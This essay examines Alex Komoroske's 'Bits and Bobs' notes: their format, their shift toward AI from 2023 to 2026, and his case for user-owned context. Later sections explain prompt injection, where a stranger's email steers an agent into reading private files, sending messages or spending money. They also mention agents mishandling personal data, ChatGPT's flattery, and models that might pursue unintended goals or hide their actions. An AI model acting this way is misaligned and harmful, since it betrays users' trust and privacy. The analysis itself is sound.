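# Alex Komoroske's "Bits and Bobs": how the weekly notes work, how they changed, and what they argue about AI

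## What the notes are and how they are made

Bits and Bobs is Alex Komoroske's series of weekly notes on software, organisations and daily life. Komoroske is a former Google product manager who now runs a startup. He publishes each issue as a long bulleted list in a public Google Doc and announces it on a mailing list. The issues go back at least to November 2023, and AI has since taken up a growing share of them.

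Komoroske took a degree in social studies with a minor in computer science, and wrote his undergraduate thesis on how power works among Wikipedia's volunteer editors. He then spent 13 years at Google. He worked there on Search, the advertising business DoubleClick and augmented reality in Google Maps, and for a time led the Chrome browser's Open Web Platform team, according to *Thinking like a gardener not a builder, organizing teams like slime mold*, Lenny's Newsletter's page for an October 2024 podcast interview. The Chrome job seems to have influenced him most. Rival browser makers share control of the web's standards, and he told Dan Shipper in an interview published as Every's *Transcript* that a product manager in that position is "under no illusion that you're in control." He next spent three years at the payments company Stripe, where he was head of corporate strategy. He is now co-founder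 and CEO of Common Tools, which is building AI software meant to keep its users' data private, so he has a commercial interest in some of the notes' arguments.

Five terms come up constantly. A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces text or code in answer to a prompt. A token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of one, and suppliers measure and price an LLM's work in tokens. An agent is an LLM set up to take actions with software tools, often over many steps. An aggregator is a company that gathers most users in one place, so that suppliers must come to it; Facebook is one of Komoroske's examples. Emergence is order that arises from many local actions without a central plan, as when strangers with no manager produce an encyclopedia. Komoroske traced his thinking about organisations to the Wikipedia thesis and his later work on web standards on his website in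 early 2023, so his interest in emergence is much older than his interest in LLMs.

### From meeting notes to Monday's issue

The fullest account of the writing routine is *Thinking like a gardener not a builder, organizing teams like slime mold* (2024), a machine-written summary of the October 2024 interview of the same title. Komoroske takes notes quickly during meetings, on a phone or a keyboard. Every day or two he moves them into the Compendium, a note-keeping program, where he corrects the spelling and adds enough context to understand each note later. On Friday afternoon he goes through all the week's notes and ticks the ones that still interest him. Over the weekend he expands those in the Google Doc, and on Monday morning he publishes.

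The official episode page supports part of this. It advises listeners to add to a notes document every day and to keep three hours free of meetings, for instance on a Friday afternoon, to review it. The mailing list supports the Monday deadline. In *Bits and Bobs 5/26/26*, which went out on a Tuesday, Komoroske (2026) attributed the delay to the Memorial Day holiday.

Komoroske built the Compendium himself. Ecosyste.ms' *card-web*, a directory entry for the code, lists it as an open-source project under his account dating from December 2018, and the project's introductory file, *Card Web*, describes it as a messy hobby project. Its most useful feature for the notes relies on embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program computes from a piece of text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists even if they share few words. The Compendium can therefore show a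 new note beside the older notes closest to it in meaning. This probably explains some of the repetition in the series, where the same idea returns months later with a new example.

The only test a note has to pass is whether it interests Komoroske again on Friday. The routine doesn't include checking whether it is true. He does try ideas out on other people. According to the machine-written summary, he looks for ideas that appeal to listeners with different backgrounds and skills, and takes a wide response as a sign that an idea has merit. This is a better test than his own enthusiasm, but it measures appeal, and an idea can appeal to many kinds of people and still be wrong. He also tries ideas out on Claude, Anthropic's LLM, which he says always praises them. "I don't want to want that, but that's what I want," he told Every. At the end of the same conversation, he said that people should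 always be looking for evidence against their own views and never are.

### The form of an issue

*Bits and Bobs 6/8/26* (Komoroske, 2026) opens with ten catchphrases, including "Herding cheetahs," "Magic jello" and "Zombie echo chambers." They do not follow the order of the text, so they work better as a teaser than as a table of contents. More than sixty top-level bullets follow, with no headings between them. Some are a single sentence, but most have indented lines underneath that add a reason, an example, a consequence or a joke.

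The notes on AI come first. They include remarks on the cost of code and on why people think chatbots are conscious, a long quotation from The Verge's review of Google's agent Gemini Spark, and a post from the makers of OpenClaw, another agent, announcing that it now works "securly" [sic] inside companies. The next notes are about designing platforms and running discussion groups. Notes near the end include a rule against ever lying to your child, the story of someone who took five times the right dose of Ozempic, and how "this is actually good" comes across differently in English and in German. Komoroske presents a complaint about Sherlock Holmes in the same layout as a claim about the future of software, and doesn't indicate which he holds more firmly. *Bits and Bobs 1/12/26* (Komoroske, 2026) also moves from AI to everyday subjects, starting with AI coding tools and ending with hamburgers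 too tall to eat.

One bullet from the June issue shows how he builds a claim out of short lines. The top line is Gresham's law, the old observation that bad money drives good money out of circulation. The lines beneath it carry the law over to ideas:

- People hold on to good ideas and share them sparingly, because a good idea gives its owner an edge.
- Bad ideas circulate freely.
- So, all else equal, a reader will meet more bad ideas than good ones in open channels such as email.
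- The world is getting noisier, since everybody now has a newsletter.
- So recommendations from trusted people matter more than before. One line further in, Komoroske names this the "meat filter": he reads what a person he knows has recommended.

The conclusion is sensible, and plenty of people would accept it without the argument, which is weaker than it looks. Its first line is true of a trading strategy, but scientists and programmers often gain by publishing a good idea before anyone else does. The analogy to Gresham's law also leaves out a condition. The law holds where people must accept both coins at the same face value, so they spend the worse one and hoard the better. Nobody has to accept a good idea and a bad one at the same value, though something similar might happen if readers can't tell the two apart until they have read them. In an essay, Komoroske would have had to deal with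 these objections. In a list of one-line steps, each line gains some plausibility from the one before, and readers have to come up with the objections themselves.

The reasoning in this bullet should also count against Komoroske's ideas in the series, since he gives them away every week in an open channel.

### Where the notes are kept

Komoroske adds issues to one Google Doc until it becomes too large, then starts another. The earliest is now labeled "Archive 1". In *Bits and Bobs 10/13/25*, Komoroske (2025) told readers that he had "overflowed the Google Doc again" and had moved to a third. *Bits and Bobs 4/28/25* (Komoroske, 2025) links to an earlier document and *Bits and Bobs 4/6/26* (Komoroske, 2026) to a later one, apparently the fourth, so a reader who wants the notes from April 2025 to April 2026 has to open three files.

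The mailing list, Komoroske's *komoroske-updates*, runs on Google Groups. It held 92 threads in early January 2026, but not all of them were issues, because Komoroske also uses the list to announce essays, talks and podcast appearances. Of the thirty most recent threads at that point, 24 were issues, and they covered 26 weeks. The list is not a complete record. The issue of 12 January 2026 did not reach it, and Komoroske sent it again two days later.

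Bobbin, a separate website, splits the issues into their top-level bullets and gives each bullet its own page. The page for *Instead of handing your agency over to LLMs* (Komoroske, 2024), for example, shows the date of the issue, links to the bullets before and after, topic tags, and a list of related bullets dated from November 2023 to June 2026. Bobbin is the nearest thing the series has to an index. It credits the notes to Komoroske but does not name its own operator, so it is safer to check its wording against the Google Doc.

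### The "gauntlet"

Komoroske defends this inconvenience in the issue of 8 June 2026, saying that the notes' Google Doc format "is itself a form of gauntlet." A gauntlet, as he describes it, is a process hard enough that only motivated people get through it. Companies can use one to release a product gradually, or to limit the harm from a risky feature, for instance by making developers type a command before they can switch it on. A gauntlet tests both whether people can get through and whether they care about what lies on the other side. He argues that a shorter gauntlet lowers the average quality of what gets through, and that such filters matter more as the world becomes noisier.

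An obstacle does tend to drive away people with little interest in what is behind it. Later in the same issue, Komoroske offers something close to evidence, a report that property crime on BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, fell by 95% after the operator put in tall fare gates. He introduces the figure with "apparently" and gives no source or time period. Even if the figure is right, it concerns people who wanted to do damage, while a slow document turns away readers with old phones and specialists with ten minutes to spare, as well as idle readers.

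The format may also not be much of a gauntlet. The emails to the mailing list usually contain the full text under the link, so subscribers can read an issue without opening the Google Doc, and Bobbin removes most of the remaining effort. There is no sign that Komoroske chose the format for its difficulty. According to the summary of the 2024 interview, the document is a tool for his own reflection, and he did not design it to be easy for others to read. This suggests that the format came first and the argument for it later.

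The more serious worry is that people who will work through sixty unsorted bullets every week are likely to be people who already enjoy how Komoroske thinks. They may be attentive, but they are not the readers most likely to tell him that he is wrong. In the bullet directly after the one on gauntlets, he warns that any closed group turns into an echo chamber unless new perspectives keep trickling in, but he does not connect the warning to his own readership. His office hours, which are open to anyone, presumably help bring in new perspectives.

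Whatever the format gains in motivated readers, it makes claims hard to find and cite. One of the ten catchphrases at the top of the June issue is "Proof of crap," but searching the issue for those words turns up nothing else; the closest match is a bullet on "proof of craft." Citing a claim is hard because the bullets have no numbers and the links in the emails go to the start of an issue. The dates can also mislead. The issue Komoroske sent on 22 December 2025 is titled *Bits and Bobs 1/22/25*, so anyone who goes by the title will date it eleven months too early.

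Correction suffers most, because readers' answers to a question appear in a later issue, and someone who finds the original question can't tell that the exchange continued. In January 2026, for example, someone proposed the chat service Discord as the online equivalent of a neighbourhood café, and Komoroske rejected the idea a week after asking the question. Factual claims can go stale in the same way. The issue of 12 January 2026 contains the flat statement that LLMs "haven't seen significant traction in enterprise yet." The issue of 8 June reproduces a headline about a company that spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. Both could be true, since five months is a long time in this field, but neither bullet refers to the other, and Komoroske does not say whether he has changed his mind.

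Few of the bullets offer evidence. Leaving aside the Ozempic story, only two in the June issue, the $500 million headline and the BART figure, include a number for something that happened. The rest rely on quotations, analogies or anecdotes, often from an unnamed friend. In one anecdote, Gemini Spark tried to move a friend's birth certificate to another folder, and he found out only because the new folder had different permissions and the system notified him. This one case is enough to show that an agent can make such a mistake, but not how often agents do.

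## How the subject matter changed from 2023 to 2026

The earliest known issue of Bits and Bobs already ends with a note on LLMs. In later issues, AI took up more space and appeared earlier. In 2023 Komoroske mostly speculated about how LLMs might affect work. By mid-2024 he was working out how to design software around them, and by 2026 he was writing about agents he used himself.

### Before the series: why companies slow down

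Komoroske's main subject before the notes was coordination. In Clearer Thinking's *Do organizations have to get slower as they grow?* (2022), a podcast interview published a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that large companies slow down even if everybody in them is able, hardworking and collaborative. His explanation, which does not involve AI, starts with the number of pairs of people who might need to talk. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number grows roughly with the square of the headcount. A team of 15 has 105 pairs and a team of 40 has 780. If both teams work on one project, there are 1,485 pairs, because each of the 15 may now have to talk to each of the 40.

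He accepted that this overstates the problem, since a manager can tell forty people something in one meeting. But he thought real companies come closer to the upper bound than most people assume, because a lot of what matters never comes up in meetings. Someone who knows the boss's "easy" task is hard may not want to say so in front of everybody. Distrust makes things worse. People blame their own lateness on traffic and a friend's on character, and an overworked team will likewise blame another team's delays on that team's character.

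His remedy was to loosen control wherever the goal is uncertain, let employees try small things outside the plan, and limit the damage any one of them can do. His evidence was a Google product he had worked on. Its daily users grew fastest in the year its leaders couldn't agree on priorities and everybody fixed small faults instead. He didn't name the product or give figures, and one good year can have many causes. Venkatesh Rao, a consultant, wrote in *Coordination Headwinds* that Komoroske's slides on the subject had become one of the five things he was most likely to send to clients.

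### The 2023 issues

*Bits and Bobs 10/30/23* (2023) is the earliest issue on record, though perhaps not the first. In it Komoroske compares the "coordination headwind," his name for the slowdown he had described to Greenberg, to entropy, because there are far more ways for people to be misaligned than aligned. He doesn't define the term or introduce the series, as if readers already knew both. He sent *Bits and Bobs 4/15/22* (Komoroske, 2024) on 15 April 2024 and got the year wrong in the title, so it isn't evidence of an earlier start. In the same email he warned that he sometimes edits the Google Doc, so the emailed copy is better evidence of what he thought on a given date.

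Most of the October 2023 issue is about thinking and working, with notes on why knowhow is richer than knowledge, how luxury brands decline, and why Slack's redesign made Komoroske angry. AI appears only in the twentieth and last bullet. His friend Dimitri had called LLMs "spackle for toil," after the paste that fills holes in walls. By toil he meant tasks that are slightly too complex to automate fully and very dull for the people who do them. Komoroske thought cheap LLMs would change which tasks can be automated, and that people everywhere might build ugly little solutions to their own problems. He added that society might not notice, because there would be no single prominent product to look at. That makes the idea hard to test, since many hidden improvements could look much the same from outside as none.

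More notes on LLMs followed within weeks. On 13 November Komoroske described a scenario-planning session on the long-range impact of LLMs on humanity, and on 4 December he added some "extra Generative AI predictions (because why not)." AI was still mostly a side topic in the notes at the time. *Bits and Bobs 12/4/23* (2023) opens with how to look at a messy but heavily used system, then turns to what a company takes on when it starts publishing its metrics.

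A week later, *Bits and Bobs 12/11/23* (2023) had two more analytical notes on AI. One distinguishes two uses of LLMs. In "convergent mode" the user wants safe, professional, average output, and a hallucination (a false statement that the LLM presents as fact) can do unlimited harm. In "divergent mode" the user wants strange ideas, and Komoroske sees no downside to hallucinations.

The other is a prediction that "AI-native" organisations will be radically smaller than others. Generalists with an LLM will be able to do good-enough work in fields where a company would otherwise hire a specialist, and the company can move faster because it has fewer people to coordinate. This is the 2022 argument with an LLM added, and the arithmetic shows why it appealed to him. Shrinking a team from 40 people to 15 removes 675 of its 780 pairs of colleagues. The argument is weakest on quality control, because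 Komoroske relies on the generalists to judge whether the LLM's work is good enough, and they are poorly placed to do that in a specialist field.

Along with grand scenarios, the speculative 2023 notes already include two of Komoroske's lasting interests: small pieces of software made for one person's needs, and companies that need fewer people.

### AI moves to the front

By the summer of 2024 the balance of topics had changed. The table below sorts the top-level bullets of the two 2023 issues just described and of *Bits and Bobs 7/1/24* (2024) into AI, organisations and other. A bullet counts as AI if it mentions LLMs, other AI or an AI product, even in passing. It counts as organisations if it doesn't mention AI and is mainly about how people work together in companies, teams or joint projects. Everything else, including most notes on software design, counts as other.

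| Issue | AI | Organisations | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits and Bobs 10/30/23* | 1 | 3 | 16 | 20 |
| *Bits and Bobs 12/11/23* | 2 | 6 | 19 | 27 |
| *Bits and Bobs 7/1/24* | 17 | 6 | 25 | 48 |

AI's share of the bullets rises from 5% and 7% in the earlier issues to 35% in the July one. Another reader might move two or three bullets between "organisations" and "other", but that would not affect the AI column. Bobbin's numbering skips one bullet in the December issue and eight in the July one. Even if none of those eight was about AI, the July share would still be 30%. One issue can't represent a whole year, and the July issue may have had more about AI than usual.

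The July figure may also be too low, because two notes that are probably about AI don't mention it. One is about how terrifying it would be to have a butler whose wages your nosy mother pays. The other is about the danger of tying a product to a single supplier in a fast-moving field.

Between the December and July issues, at least, Komoroske added AI without dropping any of his old subjects. The July issue is 21 bullets longer, and AI accounts for 15 of them. The number of notes on organisations did not fall.

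Komoroske also moved AI closer to the start of the notes. It came last in October 2023, and in December it was at numbers 26 and 27 out of 28. By July 2024 it took up ten of the first eleven bullets. In the December issue he told readers that the notes tend to run from the concrete to the abstract and "less obviously relevant to a day job," and that they could stop reading once things got too weird. If he was still following that order in July, he had come to see LLMs as more concrete and more relevant to a day job in about seven months.

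The July notes do read like those of someone designing a product. Komoroske says an LLM that works 95% of the time is hard to use without supervision, because the last 5% is extremely hard to achieve. An employee who uses one informally can catch the failures, while an automated company process can't. He concludes that individuals were getting more out of LLMs than organisations were, often without telling their bosses. In another note he suggests shortening the wait for answers by guessing what users will ask, having many LLMs prepare the answers in advance, and storing them for retrieval. This would work for common questions, but nobody could prepare answers to the specific, unique questions that he praises LLMs for answering in the same note.

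The subject matter changed gradually. *Bits and Bobs 3/11/24* (2024) opens with instructions for starting a "nerd club," a secret and optional discussion group inside a company, which Komoroske calls "the deepest magic I know." Four weeks later, he turned from what LLMs can do to who stays in charge, writing, "Instead of handing your agency over to LLMs, use them to extend your agency!" *Bits and Bobs 5/13/24* (2024) starts with the word "slop," for unwanted AI-generated content. He had watched the term spread within days from Twitter, where a friend found it, to the programmer Simon Willison's blog and then to Daring Fireball, a widely read technology blog.

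By the end of 2024, Komoroske was giving practical advice. *Bits and Bobs 11/18/24* (2024) opens by telling readers to ask what only AI makes possible instead of gluing AI onto existing things. It also says that LLMs are very good at the visible parts of websites, where much of the code is boilerplate, but less good at the architecture of a real codebase. *Bits and Bobs 11/25/24* (2024) adds that LLMs never get bored, which suits them to writing the tests that human engineers avoid. Yet a month later, *Bits and Bobs 12/23/24* (2024) compares LLMs to dowsing rods, an imprecise magic "that you should hold lightly."

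### Agents in 2025 and 2026

*Bits and Bobs 9/22/25* (Komoroske, 2025) starts with news about new AI features in the note-taking program Notion, the week's security problems with LLMs, and Google's plan to let an AI operate the Chrome browser, which Komoroske "can't believe." One of his worries is prompt injection, where an LLM wrongly treats text from an untrusted source as instructions. His years on Chrome may explain why this bothered him so much. In the 2022 interview, he said that the designers of new web features must assume that every web page is actively trying to hurt the user. The catchphrases at the top of the issue include "LLMs as prototype factories" and "Swarm Sifting Sort," but also "Hustle vs wisdom" and "The ZOPA," a negotiator's term for the range of deals that both sides would accept.

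Coding agents come up more and more from the end of 2025. Anthropic had released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February of that year. On 22 December, Komoroske listed "Feeding my chirping Claude Code chicks" first among the issue's catchphrases, apparently referring to several sessions waiting for his next instruction. *Bits and Bobs 2/9/26* (Komoroske, 2026) begins with headlines about OpenClaw's poor security and includes a note on "agentic engineering." *Bits and Bobs 3/17/26* (Komoroske, 2026) opens by contrasting Claude Code, which leaves the user with something durable, with chatbots, which don't.

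Komoroske did not think agents had reached their final form. In May 2026 he wrote that Hermes, a rival agent, had more usage than OpenClaw by some measures, and that neither was likely to be the most important one. He thought the field was still in its "Mosaic era," a reference to the early web browser, and did not yet have its AOL, the company that brought millions of American households online. *Bits and Bobs 4/27/26* (Komoroske, 2026) starts with a similar comparison, to the first iPhone, which he remembers as messy, frustrating and "unambiguously the future." Such comparisons are easy to choose in hindsight, because many other messy and frustrating products did not turn out to be the future.

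Komoroske's view of programming changed a lot over this period. In November 2024 he saw the LLM as the weak part, because it struggled with the structure of large programs. In *Bits and Bobs 6/1/26* (Komoroske, 2026), he wrote that programming had always had open-ended potential but had been too expensive, and that LLMs had opened up much more of that potential. A week later, his concern was that engineers had become too fast. He wrote that "Coding agents make engineers into cheetahs," and that herding cheetahs is impossible, whereas herding cats is an inconvenience.

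The cheetah note returns to the subject of the 2022 interview. It also complicates the December 2023 prediction that companies using AI would be nimbler because they would have fewer people to coordinate. If each person now produces far more changes for everybody else to absorb, a team of 15 may need as much coordination as a team of 40 used to. The cheetah note counts as AI rather than organisations under the sorting rule above, and so does a note on the "AI Peter Principle," a phrase from the April and May issues that borrows the old joke that companies promote people until they reach a job they can't do. A simple count of subjects would therefore exaggerate how far Komoroske has moved from his old interests.

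The latest issue on Bobbin's list, as of 17 June 2026, is dated 15 June. In it, Komoroske wrote that LLMs make "intellectual technicians" less necessary, much as he had predicted in 2023 about specialists. The issue also includes a note on how surveyors divided up the American frontier.

### What drove the change

Komoroske gives some of the causes himself, mostly small ones. The October 2023 note on LLMs and one of the two from December came from Dimitri, and a planning session prompted the November note. In May 2026 he called OpenClaw "the starter pistol for the power of agentic software," but he was describing a turning point for the industry, not explaining why his own notes changed.

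His change of job probably mattered more in 2024. This is an inference from the fact that the notes come out of his meetings, and someone who leaves corporate strategy at a payments company to run an AI startup will have different meetings. AI's share of the notes would have risen even if LLMs had stopped improving. The timing is hard to check because there is no firm founding date for Common Tools to compare with the counts. In September 2025 Komoroske sent his list a link to a talk on the company's website, but that only shows that the company existed by then, more than a year after AI had moved to the front of the notes. In the July 2024 issue he complains about apps that trap a user's data in separate "pocket universes," which suggests that he was already working on something similar. A count of every issue between December 2023 and July 2024 would help, because a sudden jump in AI's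 share would fit a new job better than a slow climb would.

Komoroske's job explains less of the later turn to agents, because he was already at Common Tools in September 2025 and his work did not obviously change between then and June 2026. The tools did change during that time, and he covered them closely in his notes, including Google's plans for Chrome, the headlines about OpenClaw, and his own sessions with Claude Code.

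## Platforms, personal data and whom AI works for

Komoroske's main argument about AI, and the reason Common Tools exists, concerns who should hold the personal data that an assistant needs. It was taking shape by early 2025, when the catchphrases of *Bits and Bobs 2/3/25* (Komoroske, 2025) included "Aggregators as overlords" and "Software that works for you." He set it out most fully later that year in his interview with Every:

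1. An assistant is only as useful as its context, the stored information about a user that software gives an LLM along with a request.
2. Whoever holds the context can use it to steer the user.
3. The companies best placed to hold it are aggregators, which earn more if users stay engaged and find it hard to leave.
4. So the context should belong to the user, and the LLM should be a part that the user can replace.

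In March 2026 Komoroske used a restaurant booking to show why an assistant needs context. If you ask it to reserve a table for two whenever one comes free at a restaurant with two Michelin stars, it also has to know your calendar and your holiday plans, and he doubts that anybody would give those to booking.com. In April he wrote that the value of context rises with the square of the amount of data. He didn't derive this formula, but it fits his earlier arithmetic about pairs of colleagues if each fact gains value from every other fact it can combine with. On that formula, splitting a person's data evenly between two services halves its total value, since 2 × (n/2)² = n²/2. The real loss is probably smaller, because most pairs of facts, such as a shoe size and a dentist's phone number, add no value when combined. The formula also implies that it would be hard to compete with a company that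 already holds most of someone's data.

Komoroske told Every that AI services could steer their users. LLMs can translate anything into anything, he said, so a service that knows you well can work out exactly how to make a sales message persuasive to you. His own bad experience was milder, a careless mixing of contexts rather than manipulation. When he asked a chatbot with a new memory feature what it knew about him, it brought up the starting salary at his company, which he had discussed with it six months earlier. Shipper countered that ChatGPT's users revolted when it became too flattering, whereas Facebook's users never revolted over their feeds. Komoroske thought people would object only when the problem was egregious. That seems right, since a slight bias toward a partner's product would be much harder to notice than constant praise.

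Komoroske called the pursuit of engagement the default way to run a technology company, rather than accusing anyone of a plot, and said that in Sam Altman's position he would do what OpenAI is doing. As an example of lock-in, he wrote in February 2026 that the AI note-taking app Granola had underdeveloped export features because the company wants users never to leave. He may be right, though a young company could also neglect exports because few customers ask for them.

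### Two layers of alignment

In AI safety, alignment usually means getting a model to pursue the aims people intend. Shipper remarked that the field had started with the fear that AI would kill everybody, and that the worry now was that it would serve ads. Komoroske replied by dividing the problem into two layers. The lower layer is the model, which he treats as stateless: it takes a query, returns an answer and stores nothing. He described its alignment problems as things like built-in biases. The upper layer is the context, which changes all the time and is full of personal meaning. He cares more about the upper layer, and thinks the choice of model matters less as long as people can switch between several stateless ones.

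The distinction is useful because a well-behaved model can still work against you if the company running it gives it the wrong instructions. But it leaves out most of what AI safety researchers worry about. A model might pursue a goal nobody gave it, conceal what it is doing, or help its user hurt other people. Private storage doesn't prevent any of this, and switching models helps only if the next one doesn't have the same fault. Statelessness also offers little protection when the model runs as an agent, because it can read the context and act on it in the same session.

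Komoroske acknowledges that models themselves can be dangerous. In a note from April 2024, which Willison (2025) reproduces on his weblog, he compared LLMs to a trained circus bear making porridge in your kitchen, and warned that they could kill you, "accidentally or intentionally." But he is usually more suspicious of companies. In May 2026 he applied an observation by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to firms that maximise shareholder value. Russell had observed that an optimising process will pursue a tiny gain on what it measures even at a catastrophic loss on anything it doesn't.

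### Paying for a private computer

Komoroske's remedy begins with payment. He told Every that if you don't pay for your computer, it is working for somebody else. He called payment necessary but not sufficient, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and he still thinks the company is pursuing engagement.

His later notes make this condition look harder to meet. In February 2026, Komoroske suggested that at least 80% of ChatGPT's users were unwilling to pay. A month later, he wrote that the subscription he valued most was Claude Max, mainly because Anthropic subsidised it so heavily. At the normal price for developers, his usage would have cost thousands of dollars a month. So even an enthusiastic customer is not paying the full cost of his own computing, and by Komoroske's rule, whoever covers the difference has some claim on what the software does. He noted in the same issue that Anthropic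 was using the subscription to push people toward its own tools.

The other half of the remedy is privacy by design. Many people with similar aims favour "local-first" software, which keeps data on the user's own devices. Komoroske finds it impractical, because copies on different devices drift apart and a laptop that is switched off can't help someone who is out with a phone. He prefers confidential computing, in which cloud hardware keeps a program's memory encrypted while the program runs. Even an engineer standing next to the machine can't read it. Users can then check the service through a procedure called remote attestation:

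- The operator publishes the service's source code, so that anyone can inspect how it handles data.
- The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has actually started, and signs it with a key that comes from the chip's manufacturer.
- A technically able user compares this fingerprint with that of the published code. If they match, the operator has not altered the software.

The idea predates the interview, since "Open Attested Runtime Fabric" is one of the catchphrases of *Bits and Bobs 2/18/25* (Komoroske, 2025). Komoroske expects most people to ask a knowledgeable friend, who has read a post by someone who audited the code, rather than check fingerprints themselves. People already trust the security of web browsers in roughly this way.

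Users would still have to trust the chip maker and hope that the auditors had missed nothing. A bigger weakness is that some of the context leaves the protected hardware if the private computer sends a request to a model run by OpenAI or Google. Komoroske relies on such suppliers not storing what they receive, which attestation can't confirm unless the model runs on confidential hardware too. A service could avoid the problem by running an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, so the quality of those models matters to his plan.

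### The Resonant Computing Manifesto

In October 2025 Komoroske emailed *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* to his list. He had drafted it with 13 other people, including Simon Willison. It officially launched in early December at an event held by WIRED magazine. The drafters use "resonance" for a quality that the architect Christopher Alexander found in buildings that make people feel at home. Willison quotes the journalist Steven Levy, who reported that the group chose the word mainly for its positive connotations.

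Four of the manifesto's five principles match the four features of good technology that Komoroske had listed for Every.

| Interview | Manifesto | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Private by design | Private | Users control their data and context |
| Human-centred | Dedicated | Software puts the user's interests first, with no conflict of interest |
| Open-ended | Adaptable | Software can meet each user's particular needs |
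| Pro-social | Prosocial | Technology helps people connect and coordinate |
| (not listed) | Plural | No single entity controls the spaces people use |

The manifesto's principles omit the two most specific parts of his remedy, payment by users and confidential computing. This makes the manifesto easier to sign but harder to apply. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions could claim to follow most of it. Yet even the software company most devoted to its customers has a conflict of interest with them over price. The manifesto leaves the details to a separate, evolving list of theses. Its drafters also wrote that they were already building tools of this kind, so Komoroske was not the only one with something to sell.

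*The Resonant Computing Manifesto* (2026) is a later wording of the October text. It makes the same argument but warns of "the seductive logic of hyper-scale" instead of just "the logic." Early signatories included the publisher Tim O'Reilly. The campaign's newsletter, Resonant Computing, later listed the investor Esther Dyson and the video maker Hank Green as signatories and announced a first gathering in New York.

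### Is ChatGPT the new AOL?

Komoroske told Every that ChatGPT is "kind of the AOL of this era." AOL ran a closed service but also gave its customers access to the web, which outgrew it. He hopes chatbots will likewise introduce people to LLMs before an open ecosystem takes over.

Shipper asked why the better comparison wasn't Microsoft, which taught people to use personal computers and built the platform that other companies' software ran on. It was a good question, because Microsoft stayed at the centre of personal computing for decades. Komoroske answered that LLMs are like the internet, and that as a child he had thought AOL's chat rooms were the whole internet. That explains why the comparison appeals to him, but it gives no reason to expect OpenAI to share AOL's fate. Asked why AOL died, he said he didn't remember, suggested that the openness of the web had won, and admitted that this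 might be "a hopeful thing."

AOL's customers could leave for a web that already existed. In the same interview, Komoroske said that an AI equivalent of the web had not yet appeared, so for now people who leave ChatGPT mostly go to another company's chatbot. He gave some weight to OpenAI letting outside developers build on its models. But Microsoft also let outside developers build on Windows, so this fits Shipper's comparison just as well.

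Komoroske's May 2026 note, in which he was still "awaiting the AOL", doesn't fit this comparison. He was now writing about agents, which may be why ChatGPT no longer counted as AOL, but he didn't explain the change. The note also reverses the order of events. In the interview, an open system overtook an earlier walled garden, whereas in the May issue messy open tools come first and a company that packages them for everybody is still to come. That ought to worry an opponent of aggregators. If the comparison works in either order, we can't use it to predict who will end up in control.

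### Can people switch models?

The premise that models are interchangeable is easier to check. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined benchmark. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo. Earlier open-weight models also trailed at release, Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

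A service that ran only open-weight models would therefore lag closed models by about three months, or six if it used only American open-weight models. That hardly matters for sorting email or booking restaurants, but it matters more for the hardest work. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, puts the dividing line at tasks of about eight hours. Both kinds of model can do shorter tasks, but closed models become able to do tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months before open ones. The newsletter Interconnects similarly argues that people keep paying for the best closed models because those models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

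Two models with the same benchmark score can still behave differently. Komoroske himself wrote in February 2026 that a model's quality is less about benchmarks than about how it feels to use. In March he advised building with the worst model you can get away with, because every better one will then work too. That should keep switching easy for routine jobs, but it means giving up whatever only the best model can do. The premise that models are easy to switch is fairly sound for the personal assistant he has in mind.

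### The "Silo Wars"

People who want to own their context first have to get it out of the services that hold it now, which Komoroske calls silos. In March 2026 he announced that "The Silo Wars have begun!" after Amazon won a court order blocking a shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI search company. According to the news summary he quoted, the court accepted Amazon's claim that the agent had entered password-protected accounts without authorisation, even though the users had given permission. In June he described a campaign by Strava, the fitness-tracking service, against programs that copy its data as another early shot in these wars. He argues that companies resist because a service people reach only through an agent becomes a "dumb pipe," which they never think about and can easily replace.

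The Amazon order is a serious problem for Komoroske's remedy, because encryption doesn't help if a user's permission isn't enough to let software into their own account. Part of the answer would have to come from the law. But when Shipper asked what he would do if he could pass any one law, Komoroske had none to propose. He said regulation has its own side effects and that he prefers to look for technical points of leverage.

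Some limits on access also protect other people. In February he quoted the security researcher John Scott-Railton: "I trust you, but your AI agent is a snitch." A friend who gives an agent their Signal messages also gives it the ones you sent them. Saying that context belongs to the user doesn't settle who owns a conversation between two users.

### Agents "with razor blades"

Komoroske traces the silos back to a security rule. Browsers keep each website's data separate, and phones isolate apps in a similar way. This makes a new site safe to try, because it starts with none of your data, but it also makes data hard to combine. Most people will choose a scheduling feature in Google Calendar over a startup's clever tool that does much the same, because Google already has their calendar. He calls this "data gravity."

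Komoroske described the trade-off to Every as an "iron triangle," in which a safe system can have only two of three things: unvetted code, sensitive data, and network access. Web pages go without the sensitive data, and app stores go without the unvetted code. Shipper objected that Windows had thrived without an app store, and Komoroske agreed that this was possible but more dangerous.

Agents break it too, because of prompt injection. An email from a stranger effectively becomes unvetted code, and the agent reading it may be able to read private files, send messages or spend money. Database programmers solved a similar problem by marking data so that software won't run it as commands. That works because database commands follow a strict grammar, which ordinary language lacks, so Komoroske doubts that anyone can fix prompt injection inside the LLM.

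His notes on OpenClaw combine enthusiasm and alarm. In *Bits and Bobs 2/2/26* (Komoroske, 2026) he called it the most interesting thing in AI since ChatGPT. A week later, he wrote that Apple could never have released it, because its security was too reckless for a mass-market product. By June he was comparing OpenClaw and Google's Gemini Spark to agents running around with razor blades. The Verge's reviewer, whom he quoted at length, complained instead that Spark had casually mentioned the names and ages of the reviewer's children. An agent that belonged entirely to its user would solve the problem of what Google knows, but it could still be tricked by a stranger's email.

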